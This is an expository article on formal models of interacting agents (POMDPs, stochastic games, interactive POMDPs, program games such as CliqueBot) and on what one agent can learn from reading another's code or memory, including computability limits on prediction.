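# Agents that can read each other's internals: formal models, and what POMDPs and stochastic games leave out

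## What are the standard models of interacting agents, and what are an agent's internals?

Game theory and the theory of sequential decisions study agents whose results depend on what other agents do. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. The standard models connect agents only through a shared environment. One agent acts, the environment changes, and another agent observes part of the change. An agent's internals, meaning its memory, its beliefs and the rule it follows, stay private unless its actions reveal them. This is a fair approximation for people, but it can fail completely for programs, because a program is text that another program can take as input. A smaller body of theory covers how agents should act, and which outcomes they can reach, when they can inspect one another in this way.

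### Two programs and one dilemma

Two programs, A and B, are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each outputs a single move, cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment in early 1950, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. The payoffs are in points, with A's listed first.

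| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that neither program can read the other's code. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

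If each program receives the other's source code before it moves, the payoffs stay the same, but the argument for defection no longer holds. That argument compared A's two moves while holding B's move fixed, and B's move can now depend on A's code. For example, B might cooperate if A's code matches its own and defect otherwise. A programmer who makes A an exact copy of B then earns 3, and one who writes anything else earns at most 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CliqueBot and credits it to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz. Games in which players submit programs that read each other's code are called program games, and they have their own equilibrium theory.

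### Best response and Nash equilibrium

The reasoning in the first version of the scene has a general form. A best response is a choice that gives an agent the highest expected payoff against some fixed choice by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write πᵢ for agent i's choice, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. The combination π* is an equilibrium if

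Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ.

Nobody gains by changing alone, *provided the others stay as they are*.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even if the players may randomise. If B cooperates with probability q, A earns an average of 3q by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting earns 1 + q more, which is always at least one point. Defection is therefore A's only best response to anything B might do, and the same is true for B.

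A game can have more than one equilibrium. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of two cars at an intersection, each of which can rush or yield. Without randomisation, this game has two equilibria, one for each car that might go first, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

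### Policies, hidden states and shared worlds

Memory and beliefs start to matter when agents act repeatedly. Each agent then chooses a policy, which is a rule that maps its past observations and actions to an action or to probabilities of actions. Game theorists usually say "strategy", "player" and "payoff" where machine learning researchers say "policy", "agent" and "reward".

The basic model for one agent with imperfect information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀, γ⟩:

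- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | a, s′) the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.
- b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
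- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. *State Uncertainty*, a 2022 textbook chapter, illustrates the model with a caregiver and a baby. The baby is hungry or sated, and the caregiver can feed it, sing to it or ignore it, but can only judge its state by whether it cries. Suppose a hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a sated one with probability 0.1, and the caregiver starts from even odds. After one cry, the probability of hunger is 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.89, by Bayes' rule. The agent's belief state is this probability distribution over the hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well, although computing it exactly is infeasible for most problems that aren't small.

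A stochastic game, by contrast, has several agents, all of whom can see the state of the world. Its tuple is ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ⟩, where N is the number of agents and each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. The transition function T(s′ | s, **a**) now depends on the joint action **a**, the list of all the agents' actions. Two caregivers who could both see whether the baby was hungry would be playing a stochastic game. If both feed it, they share the penalty for feeding, 2.5 each instead of 5, so each has an interest in what the other is about to do.

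A partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, combines the two models in the tuple ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, b₀, γ⟩. Each agent has its own observation set Ωᵢ and observation function Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′). In every round, each agent picks an action based on its own history. The environment then draws the next state, sends each agent an observation and assigns the rewards, and each agent adds its action and observation to its history. A POSG is a POMDP if there is only one agent, and a stochastic game if every agent observes the true state.

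The definition doesn't guarantee that an agent sees the others' actions, or even its own reward. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside. Beliefs are also harder to form. To predict the baby's state, one caregiver has to guess what the other will do, which depends on the other's guess about the first, and so on without an obvious end. Interactive POMDPs are meant to capture this regress by including models of the other agents in the state.

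Nash equilibrium also applies to POSGs. For a fixed number of rounds, one can list every complete plan an agent could follow, with an action for each sequence of observations, and make a table whose rows and columns are the agents' plans. *State Uncertainty* shows that a Nash equilibrium of that table is an equilibrium of the POSG. The table grows quickly with the number of rounds. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 2 deterministic plans for one round, 8 for two and 128 for three.

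Those counts also show how little behaviour reveals about a plan. A three-round plan has seven entries: one for the first move, two for the second and four for the third. A single play of the game uses only three of them. Sixteen plans share those three entries and differ only in the other four, and an observer who saw everything the agent saw and did still could not tell which of them it was following.

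### A controller with two states

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fits this framework. The world has only one state, and each agent observes the other's last move. Tit for tat, probably the best-known policy for this game, cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other agent's last move.

The policy is defined as a function of the whole history, but an agent can follow it without storing the whole history. It only needs a finite controller, which has a few internal nodes, one of which is active at any time, and rules for which action to take in each node and which node comes next. Two nodes are enough for tit for tat.

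| Active node | Move | Next node if the other cooperates | Next node if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 2 |

If the opponent plays C, D, C, C, the controller is in node 1 for the first two rounds, node 2 for the third and node 1 again for the fourth, so it plays C, C, D, C. The controller earns 3, 0, 5 and 3, and the opponent earns 3, 5, 0 and 3, for a total of 11 points each.

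The controller's memory is the number of the active node, a single bit that can change during the game. Its program is the table, which stays fixed.

### What there is to read inside an agent

An agent's internals are whatever inside it determines its behaviour. Tit for tat has very few. More complex agents have more, and it helps to distinguish six kinds.

*Memory* is what the agent has stored from its past. In Murphy's general scheme, every agent has an internal state that it revises after each observation and feeds into its policy. This state can be anything from one bit to a full transcript of the past. *Beliefs* are the part of the state that assigns probabilities to things the agent cannot see, such as the caregiver's 0.89. A belief can also be about another agent. In fictitious play, for example, a player counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as the probabilities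 of the next move, and plays a best response to those probabilities.

*Preferences* are the rewards or goals by which the agent ranks outcomes. They may not be written down anywhere inside it. The tit-for-tat table, for example, contains no payoffs, so a reader would find no preferences in it. The *random seed* matters for agents that randomise. A policy that cooperates half the time is usually implemented as a deterministic procedure with a random number as an extra input, so anyone who has the procedure and the number can work out the move.

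The *program* is the rule that turns memory and observations into actions and new memory. The *learning rule* is the procedure an agent uses to change its program with experience, for example by adjusting a neural network's parameters after each reward.

An agent does *state reading* when it observes another agent's current memory or beliefs, and *policy reading* when it observes the rule or program the other agent will use to choose its actions. Either kind of reading can be useless without the other.

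A second controller shows why. It has the same table as tit for tat, including both columns of next nodes, except that it plays C in node 2 as well. Its active node still records the opponent's last move, but its action doesn't depend on that record. Against the same sequence of opposing moves, the two controllers are in the same node in every round, so a state reader with perfect access to the active node could never tell them apart from that alone.

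The difference between the two machines affects the best plan and its score. Suppose two rounds remain, node 1 is active, and the opponent has cooperated in every round so far, as either machine would have done. Against the unconditional cooperator, the best plan is to defect twice, for 10 points. Against tit for tat, defecting twice earns 5 and then 1, so the best plan is to cooperate first and defect in the last round, for 8. No record of the past can distinguish these cases, because they differ only in how the machine would respond to a defection that has not happened, which is specified in its program.

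An agent that reads only another agent's policy may still be unable to predict its next move. For example, an agent that joins a game halfway through and reads the tit-for-tat table learns how the controller answers every move, but not which node is active, so it cannot tell whether the next move will be C or D. If it also knew the active node, it could predict the next move with certainty. If the controller randomised, the reader would need the seed as well.

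The boundary between memory and program is less clear for agents that learn. Someone who copies a neural network's parameters today has the policy it follows today, but also needs the learning rule to predict what it will do after another thousand rounds. Over that longer period, today's parameters are part of the agent's memory. A policy in the full sense, a map from entire histories to actions, includes the learning. Policy reading can therefore mean reading only the current rule or also reading how it will change, and the two give different predictions.

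Some training methods already need this kind of access. In the policy-gradient methods that Yang and Wang describe, each agent's parameters move in the direction that raises its expected reward, and calculating that direction involves averaging over what all the agents' policies would do. The other agents' policies must therefore be observable, which Yang and Wang call a strong assumption for many real applications. Training uses this access, but the resulting policies still take only the state of the world as input.

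Communication differs from both kinds of reading. *State Uncertainty* adds communication to a POSG by giving the agents extra actions, called messages, which other agents receive through their observation functions. The sender's policy picks the message like any other action, so a controller in node 2 can send the message "I am in node 1".

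## Why do the standard models hide agents' internals from each other?

In a POSG, an agent learns about the others only through its observation function, Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′), which depends on the joint action and the new state of the world, but not on other agents' memories or policies. The transition function, T(s′ | s, **a**), doesn't take these as inputs either, so what an agent remembers or believes can affect the world only through the action it takes. An agent is opaque if its internals reach others only through its actions and their effects.

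No record of past cooperation could distinguish tit for tat from the controller that always cooperates, because agent i's observations depend on the controllers only through the states and joint actions. Given those, the probability of the observations is the product of Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′) over all rounds, which doesn't include either controller's table.

### Two assumptions about other minds

Most definitions leave this restriction implicit. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) states it as two assumptions when it sets out the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wanted the I-POMDP to fix a weakness of ordinary POMDPs, in which an agent has to treat everyone else as noise in the transition function. The agent can allow for a 10% chance that somebody opens a door, but it can't revise that figure as it learns more about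 who is there.

An I-POMDP adds the other agent to the state. For agent i facing one other agent j, the interactive states are

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ,

where S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ the set of possible models of j. Each model is a triple ⟨hⱼ, fⱼ, Oⱼ⟩. The first part, hⱼ, is the history of what j has observed, fⱼ is a function from such histories to probabilities of actions, and Oⱼ describes how the environment supplies j with observations. So hⱼ is j's memory and fⱼ its policy. Some models are as simple as a finite controller. Others treat j as a rational agent with preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about i. Agent i holds a probability distribution over all of this at once.

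In an ordinary POMDP, an action can change any part of the state. If the same were true of interactive states, i's actions could directly change j's beliefs or preferences, and an observation function defined on interactive states would let i observe them directly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule out both possibilities.

| Assumption | Content | Resulting function |
|---|---|---|
| Model Non-manipulability | No agent's action changes another agent's model directly | Tᵢ: S × A × S → [0, 1] |
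| Model Non-observability | No agent observes another agent's model directly | Oᵢ: S × A × Ωᵢ → [0, 1] |

Here A stands for the set of joint actions. Both functions have S where they might have had ISᵢ.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi base both assumptions, non-manipulability and non-observability, on the autonomy of agents. Non-manipulability excludes what they call direct "mind control", so agent i can change j's beliefs only by changing something in the environment that j then observes. Non-observability makes j's observations, beliefs and preferences private. They postulate these properties rather than argue that all agents have them, and they call non-manipulability a simplifying assumption.

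Interactive POMDPs don't restrict the reward function. It can depend on the whole interactive state, so agent i may care about what agent j believes even though i can neither see nor set those beliefs, as a teacher cares about what a pupil has understood. The physical state can also include factors that affect how well j senses things, and i can observe and change those. In a model of two robots, i could notice that j's camera lens is dirty, or smear it, without access to what j concludes from the picture.

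*Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) applies the framework to a case where both assumptions look natural. A defender runs a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to attract intruders. An intruder may want to steal data, manipulate data or establish a lasting presence. The defender can't observe this aim directly, so it has to infer it from noisy logs and from the decoy files the intruder touches. It also can't edit the intruder's beliefs, so it tries to influence them by planting decoys or making the machine misreport the intruder's access rights. In the tests, this defender recognised the intruder's intent much more accurately than defences that didn't engage the intruder or that deployed every decoy at once.

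The intruders in those tests were programs following policies that Shinde and colleagues had computed in advance. The defender had models of all three types of intruder but no way to read an intruder's type directly.

### What the assumptions buy

The main benefit is a belief update that looks much like the one for POMDPs. After i has acted and received observation oᵢ, its new belief is

bᵢ′(s′, mⱼ′) ∝ Σ bᵢ(s, mⱼ) · Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ) · T(s′ | s, **a**) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | **a**, s′) · τ(mⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, mⱼ′).

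The sum runs over the old states and models and over j's possible actions and observations. The symbol ∝ means that i rescales the results so they add up to 1. The factor τ is 1 if j would move from model mⱼ to mⱼ′ after doing aⱼ and seeing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. In words, i works out what j probably did, how that affected the world, what j probably saw as a result, and how j's beliefs then changed.

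Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other gains 10, and listening loses 1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. Two agents, i and j, play at the same time, and each may also hear a creak if the other opens a door. Suppose i knows that j initially considers the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. Then i can work out that j will listen and, depending on the growl it hears, will assign a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. Now i listens too, and hears a growl on the left and no creak.

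| Tiger | j's probability for "left" | i's belief before its own growl | i's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that j thinks so too, though all it has observed about j is silence. The table also shows that if i could see that j's probability was 0.85, i's own would rise from 0.85 to about 0.97. With one move left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if i's probability is above 0.9, so seeing j's probability would change what i should do.

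The proof of the update uses both assumptions. Non-manipulability guarantees that everything about j except its beliefs stays the same from one round to the next, so i never has to consider whether its own last action changed j's preferences. Non-observability guarantees that j's observation depends only on the physical state and the actions. Without it, j's observation could also depend on i's beliefs, possibly including those i is still revising.

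Other results carry over from POMDPs if the nesting of beliefs is finite. At level 0, an agent treats the other as noise. At level 1, it models a level-0 agent, at level 2 an agent of level 1 or lower, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that value iteration converges to a unique solution for any finite level. Value iteration computes the value of each belief for longer and longer horizons, and each step multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ. They also prove that the value function is piecewise linear and convex for any finite horizon. This means that on a graph of value against belief, it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each plan. An algorithm can therefore work with a list of plans instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

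If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a level-l problem still requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, so ten models at each of three levels means about a thousand. Like POMDPs, the problem is PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones. With unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the update.

The two assumptions are also less essential to these theorems than their place in the definition suggests. The convergence proof relies on discounting and bounded values, and the assumptions affect it only through the form of the belief update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi chose to study autonomous agents, which simplified their formulas, but the proof does not show that a theory of readable agents would have no solutions.

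### Knowing a policy without responding to it

Opaque agents can know a lot about each other. In one common interpretation of Nash equilibrium, the players know one another's strategies. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), which is a POSG in which all the agents share one reward, is an even clearer case. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that work on these models assumes that a central planner computes the best joint policy and then gives each agent its part. The planner could also give each agent the whole joint policy.

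Even so, no agent's behaviour responds to another's policy. Suppose the planner has told the first of two caregivers to feed the baby after a cry and the second to sing. Someone then replaces the second caregiver's policy with one that ignores the baby. The first caregiver's policy is a function πᵢ: Hᵢ → Δ(Aᵢ), from its own history to probabilities of its own actions, and πⱼ isn't an argument of that function. So the first caregiver goes on feeding the baby after each cry. Its behaviour may eventually differ if it can observe effects of the change, but only because its history differs.

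CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If its opponent is a copy and someone changes a line of the opponent's code, CliqueBot's move changes before the opponent has done anything. The definition of equilibrium requires holding a player like this fixed, which means fixing its program rather than its move.

Agent i in an I-POMDP comes closer to reading another agent's internals than an agent in an equilibrium model does, because i has explicit beliefs about agent j's policy and adjusts its actions to them. But those beliefs change only when i observes something in the physical world, so a change in j's policy that has not yet affected j's actions does not affect i either.

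### Infiltration and exfiltration

This section has so far treated opacity as all or nothing, but *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) proposes a way to measure it by degrees. The paper covers living systems in general, with boundaries such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border. It divides the complete state of the world at time t into four parts: the interior, or viscera, Vₜ; the active boundary Aₜ, which the interior mainly controls; the passive boundary Pₜ, which the environment mainly controls; and the environment Eₜ. For an agent, the active boundary is its actions and the passive boundary is its perceptions.

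The measure uses conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average, if one already knows Z. Critch defines

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

Agg combines the values for different times, for example by taking their average or maximum. Exfiltration is information that passes from the interior to the outside without going through the agent's actions. Infiltration is influence from outside that bypasses the agent's perceptions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 essay that restates Critch's idea in plain language, equates exfiltration with mind reading and its absence with privacy.

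A POSG has zero exfiltration. To see this for agent j, stop the clock in each round when all the agents have chosen their actions but the world hasn't moved yet. V is j's memory, program and random seed, A is the action it has just chosen, and P is its latest observation. E is everything else, which includes the state of the world and the other agents with their own memories and chosen actions. The next state comes from T, which uses the current state and the joint action. The observations come from the functions O, which use the joint action and the new state. The other agents then update their memories and choose again, using only what they remember and have just observed. Apart from fresh chance events, every input to these steps lies in A or E. Someone who knows A, P and E therefore learns nothing more about the next P and E from looking at V, and the mutual information is zero in every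 round. (Infiltration is zero too, provided one counts observing and acting as separate steps.)

Now suppose agent i gains a sensor that reads one bit of j's memory, which j set by a private coin toss and hasn't acted on. Before the reading, someone who knows A, P and E has even odds of guessing the bit, or one bit of uncertainty. After the reading, i's memory, which is part of E, contains the bit, so exfiltration in that round is one bit. If the sensor were right only nine times out of ten, exfiltration would be about 0.53 bits. If j had used the coin toss to choose its move, cooperating on heads and defecting on tails, the move would already reveal the bit and exfiltration would be zero again.

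One limit on measuring reading this way is that mutual information depends on a probability distribution, here over entire histories of the world. Two CliqueBots that are certain to meet have zero exfiltration, because reading a program that could not have been different provides no information. The measure detects policy reading only if the distribution includes other programs that the agent being read might have had. If j's plan for a three-round game is equally likely to be any of the 128 deterministic ones, an agent that reads it before the first move gains seven bits. A single play would have revealed three of those bits through j's actions.

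The other is that exfiltration measures information that flows during the game, not what one agent knows about another. Suppose a programmer copies j's source code into i before the game begins. The copy belongs to E from the start, so reading it adds nothing to the total. Agent i can still run the copy and respond to j's policy, as CliqueBot does. Exfiltration during the game can therefore be zero even if one agent fully read the other's policy beforehand.

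### Disputes about the boundary

Critch describes his boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once the variables' values are known, learning about one side gives no further information about the other. Critics have questioned whether agents have such blankets.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, objected that agents move. Suppose a model's variables describe small regions of space at particular times. A grasshopper passes through different regions if it jumps left than if it jumps right. If the direction depends on what it senses, no set of variables chosen in advance encloses the grasshopper and nothing else. One reply, in the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, was that the objection holds only if the variables must be places. They can instead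 be properties that travel with the animal, such as its temperature, its hunger and the light around it. Demski later withdrew the objection. But the essay's author noted in the same discussion that someone has to find the grasshopper before they can define variables that follow it. Such variables may also lack the causal arrows that Critch uses to tell perceptions from actions.

Scott Garrabrant, who developed a related formalism called Cartesian frames, accepted most of Critch's account but doubted the division of boundaries into active and passive parts. He suggested that both sides control some parts of a boundary and neither side controls others. Critch proposed assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, using the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a division but did not find it obvious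 that the resulting categories were natural.

These disputes matter most to someone who wants to locate agents in a physical description of the world. A POSG starts from a list of agents, each with its own actions and observations, so the modeller has already decided where the boundaries are. Real agents may not keep to those boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of people's brain waves, which spread into their surroundings, and suggests that people work to reduce leaks, for instance by taking evasive action when they suspect that someone can predict them.

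The assumption that an agent is sealed off from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it is often called "Cartesian", after Descartes' separation of mind and matter. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how such agents might reason, makes the agent's side of the boundary explicit. It starts from a POMDP without rewards and adds a set of internal states. Four maps connect the parts: the environment produces observations, observations change the internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. The observation map takes only environmental states as input, and the internal state affects the environment only through actions, so the model describes the agent's internal state but doesn't let anyone outside observe it.

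The addition barely changes which behaviour is optimal. Any POMDP has an equivalent model of this kind, with the agent's beliefs as its internal states. The converse can fail, but only for a reason the essay describes as basically technical. A POMDP agent has infinitely many possible beliefs, whereas the new model may have finitely many internal states.

The essay also criticizes its own starting point. In reality nothing separates an agent from its environment, so Cartesian boundaries are only part of the description. Its drawing of the boundary comes from *Embedded Agents*, the first part of *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent that discovers it is part of the world might continue to function, as people did when they learned that they were made of atoms. But it might also start to treat becoming a different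 kind of agent as an available action, which the model's fixed set of actions does not include.

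## What can an agent learn from another agent's code or memory, and what stays out of reach?

What agent i can learn about agent j depends on whether it sees j's program, memory, random seed or some combination of them. We assume for now that what i reads is genuine and complete, unlike the partial views that Duclaux and colleagues describe with functions called transparency maps.

### What each part adds to a prediction

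Tit for tat uses one bit of memory to record whether the other player last cooperated (node 1) or defected (node 2). Four programs use this memory, one for each way of assigning cooperate or defect to the two nodes.

| Program | Move in node 1 | Move in node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | D |
| Reverse tit for tat | D | C |
| Always defect | D | D |

Suppose j runs one of these four, each with equal probability, and has been playing for a while against a stranger who tosses a fair coin to choose each move. Agent i sees j's moves but not the stranger's, and has to predict j's next move. Agent i's uncertainty is one bit at even odds, about 0.47 bits when i is 90% sure, and zero bits when i is certain.

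| What i has | Bits of uncertainty left, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| j's last three moves | 0.67 |
| An endless record of j's moves | 0.5 |
| j's current memory | 1 |
| j's program | 0.5 |
| j's program and current memory | 0 |

Knowing j's memory without its program doesn't help predict j's move here, because in either node two of the four programs cooperate and two defect. Knowing only the program determines the move if j always makes the same one, and leaves even odds otherwise. Knowing both leaves no uncertainty, so the memory adds half a bit on average for someone who already has the program.

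Seeing j's past moves helps i predict the next one, up to a point. If j's last three moves are all the same, which happens five times in eight, i can be 90% sure that the next one will match. If they differ, j must be running tit for tat or its reverse, and i has only a 50% chance of predicting the next move. Even an endless record of j's moves leaves i with at least half a bit of uncertainty on average about the next one, because i never sees the coin tosses that j is responding to.

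j's memory is more useful to i if i can log it alongside the moves, because each round then reveals one entry in j's table. After three such rounds, there is a 1 in 8 chance that j's current node hasn't come up yet, so reading the current memory leaves i with 0.125 bits of uncertainty on average. State reading can gradually replace policy reading, but only for the nodes that j has visited.

If j deviates from its table whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1, an agent that reads both j's program and its memory still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether j will deviate. It can remove that uncertainty only by also knowing the seed of j's random number generator.

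With all three parts, i can usually run a copy of j and see what it does. The exception is a program whose output depends on the machine it runs on. For example, a chess program that plays the best move it has found after one second may choose differently on a faster computer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention processor speed and available memory as such factors, and call a description of an agent that includes them its complete type.

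The learning rule matters over longer periods. Suppose j starts as the unconditional cooperator, but whenever a round earns it 0 points, it changes the entry for its current node to D. If the other player defects in the first two rounds, j cooperates in both but changes one entry after each, then defects from the third round on, whatever the other player does. Someone who read only the initial table would predict j's first two moves correctly and all the later ones wrongly.

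### Situations that have not occurred

An endless record of j's moves and a copy of its program both leave half a bit of uncertainty about the next move, but the program is more useful. Suppose i takes over from the stranger and wants to know how j will respond if i cooperates. The answer can be looked up in the program, but the record may only narrow j's strategy down to tit for tat or its reverse, which respond in opposite ways.

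Agent i could learn how j responds by experimenting in the real game, but it would lose points, and some experiments only work once. With a copy of j's program, i can test j's response to any history without j ever experiencing it.

Behaviour can leave such questions open even if the observer knows what the agent wants and how competent it is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients and always picks the one with the better expected outcome. The observer has a complete record of treatments, blood pressures and outcomes. The system then starts treating patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value.

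Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, meaning two accounts of what causes what, that fit the record equally well. Their equations imply these rates of good outcomes:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system that uses the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that uses the second will choose treatment 0. More data of the same kind wouldn't help the observer, because both models make the same predictions about it.

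The record does narrow the range of possible values for the advantage the system sees in treatment 1, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in general, an observer can rule out a choice only if some alternative is better under every world model that fits the record. Such an alternative is more likely to exist if the new situation was already common in the old data.

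Access to the system's internals could settle which world model it uses, but reading them may not be enough. Bellot and colleagues use world models to represent the system's decisions mathematically, and do not claim that the system contains one in recognisable form. Someone with the code may still have to run it on the new patients to see what it chooses.

### Questions that no general procedure can answer

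Running a program on one history shows what it does on that history. Agent i will often want to know something about all histories, or about a game with no fixed end, and even complete access to the code is not always enough for that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

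The problem carries over to agents that always move promptly. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P for t steps in round t, then cooperates if P is still running and defects if P has finished. Another agent can easily predict its move in round 1,000 by running P for 1,000 steps. But the agent eventually defects if and only if P halts, so a procedure that could determine whether each agent ever defects would solve the halting problem.

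Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to interactive agents by treating a task's code and a string of random numbers as the agent's input, and the resulting history as its output. The agent then computes a function like any other program, so no procedure can decide for every agent whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

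The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to understand. For example, the unconditional cooperator clearly never defects. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. CliqueBot can therefore always tell whether it faces an exact copy. However, it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra comment.

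If every program must stop after a fixed number of steps, the theorem no longer applies, because a reader can run each program to the end. But it may have to run the program many times. To check that j never defects in a 50-round game, i may need to try every sequence of 50 moves that i could play, about 10¹⁵ of them. At a billion sequences per second, this takes 13 days for 50 rounds and about 40 trillion years for 100.

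If j is a finite controller, i can take a shortcut by following the arrows from node to node to see which nodes j can reach. This works well for one bit of memory, but a controller with 300 bits can have more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chen, Tang and Wang, in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, similarly find that in repeated games between programs with limited running time, computing the best response to a strategy is much harder than running the strategy.

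### The contrary agent

Some agents can't be predicted correctly by anyone who has to tell them the prediction, even someone who fully understands their code. For example, a two-line program can take the prediction as input, then play D if the prediction is C and C if the prediction is D. Someone who has read the code and overhears the prediction knows exactly what the program will do.

Keeping the prediction secret helps only if the agent can't work it out. A program can obtain a copy of its own text by a standard construction, so if the contrary agent has the predictor's code, it can run the predictor on that text and do the opposite of the prediction. The predictor then either gives a wrong answer or never answers, so no predictor can be right about every program. This is a diagonal argument, and Turing's theorem has a proof of the same kind, with "halt" and "run forever" in place of the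 two moves.

When running time is limited, the result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has more. A contrary agent that can run the predictor to the end always proves the prediction wrong. If the predictor has much more time, the agent runs out of time before its simulation of the predictor produces an answer. The predictor can then run the agent to the end and predict what it does when its time runs out.

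The predictor may also be able to make a correct prediction by announcing a probability. If the agent responds to "I expect you to cooperate with probability p" by cooperating with probability 1 − p, then announcing one half is correct. But an agent that always defects when p is at least one half, and always cooperates otherwise, makes every announcement wrong.

### Having the code and being able to use it

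The bits in the table above measure only information, on the assumption that i can work out everything that follows from what it has read. That assumption may be false even for short, fast programs.

Suppose agent j accepts a message before each round, and its code contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. It defects if the message consists of those two primes and cooperates otherwise. Agent i can read the code, understand exactly what would make j defect, and instantly check any particular message. The code determines the primes, so i has no uncertainty about them in the information-theoretic sense. But i can't write the message that would make j defect, because no publicly known method would find the primes in a reasonable time on today's computers.

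Chess has the same feature. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, so nothing about the game is uncertain. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* cites Herbert Simon, who developed the theory of bounded rationality, for the view that the uncertainty players experience comes from their inability to compute the consequences.

Classical game theory ignores this difference because it assumes that a rational agent picks the best option however hard it is to find. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* shows that no program can be perfectly rational in this sense, even when no other agent is involved. If a perfectly rational agent were rewarded for saying correctly whether a given program halts, it would have to answer correctly every time, which no program can do.

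### Best responses that no program can find

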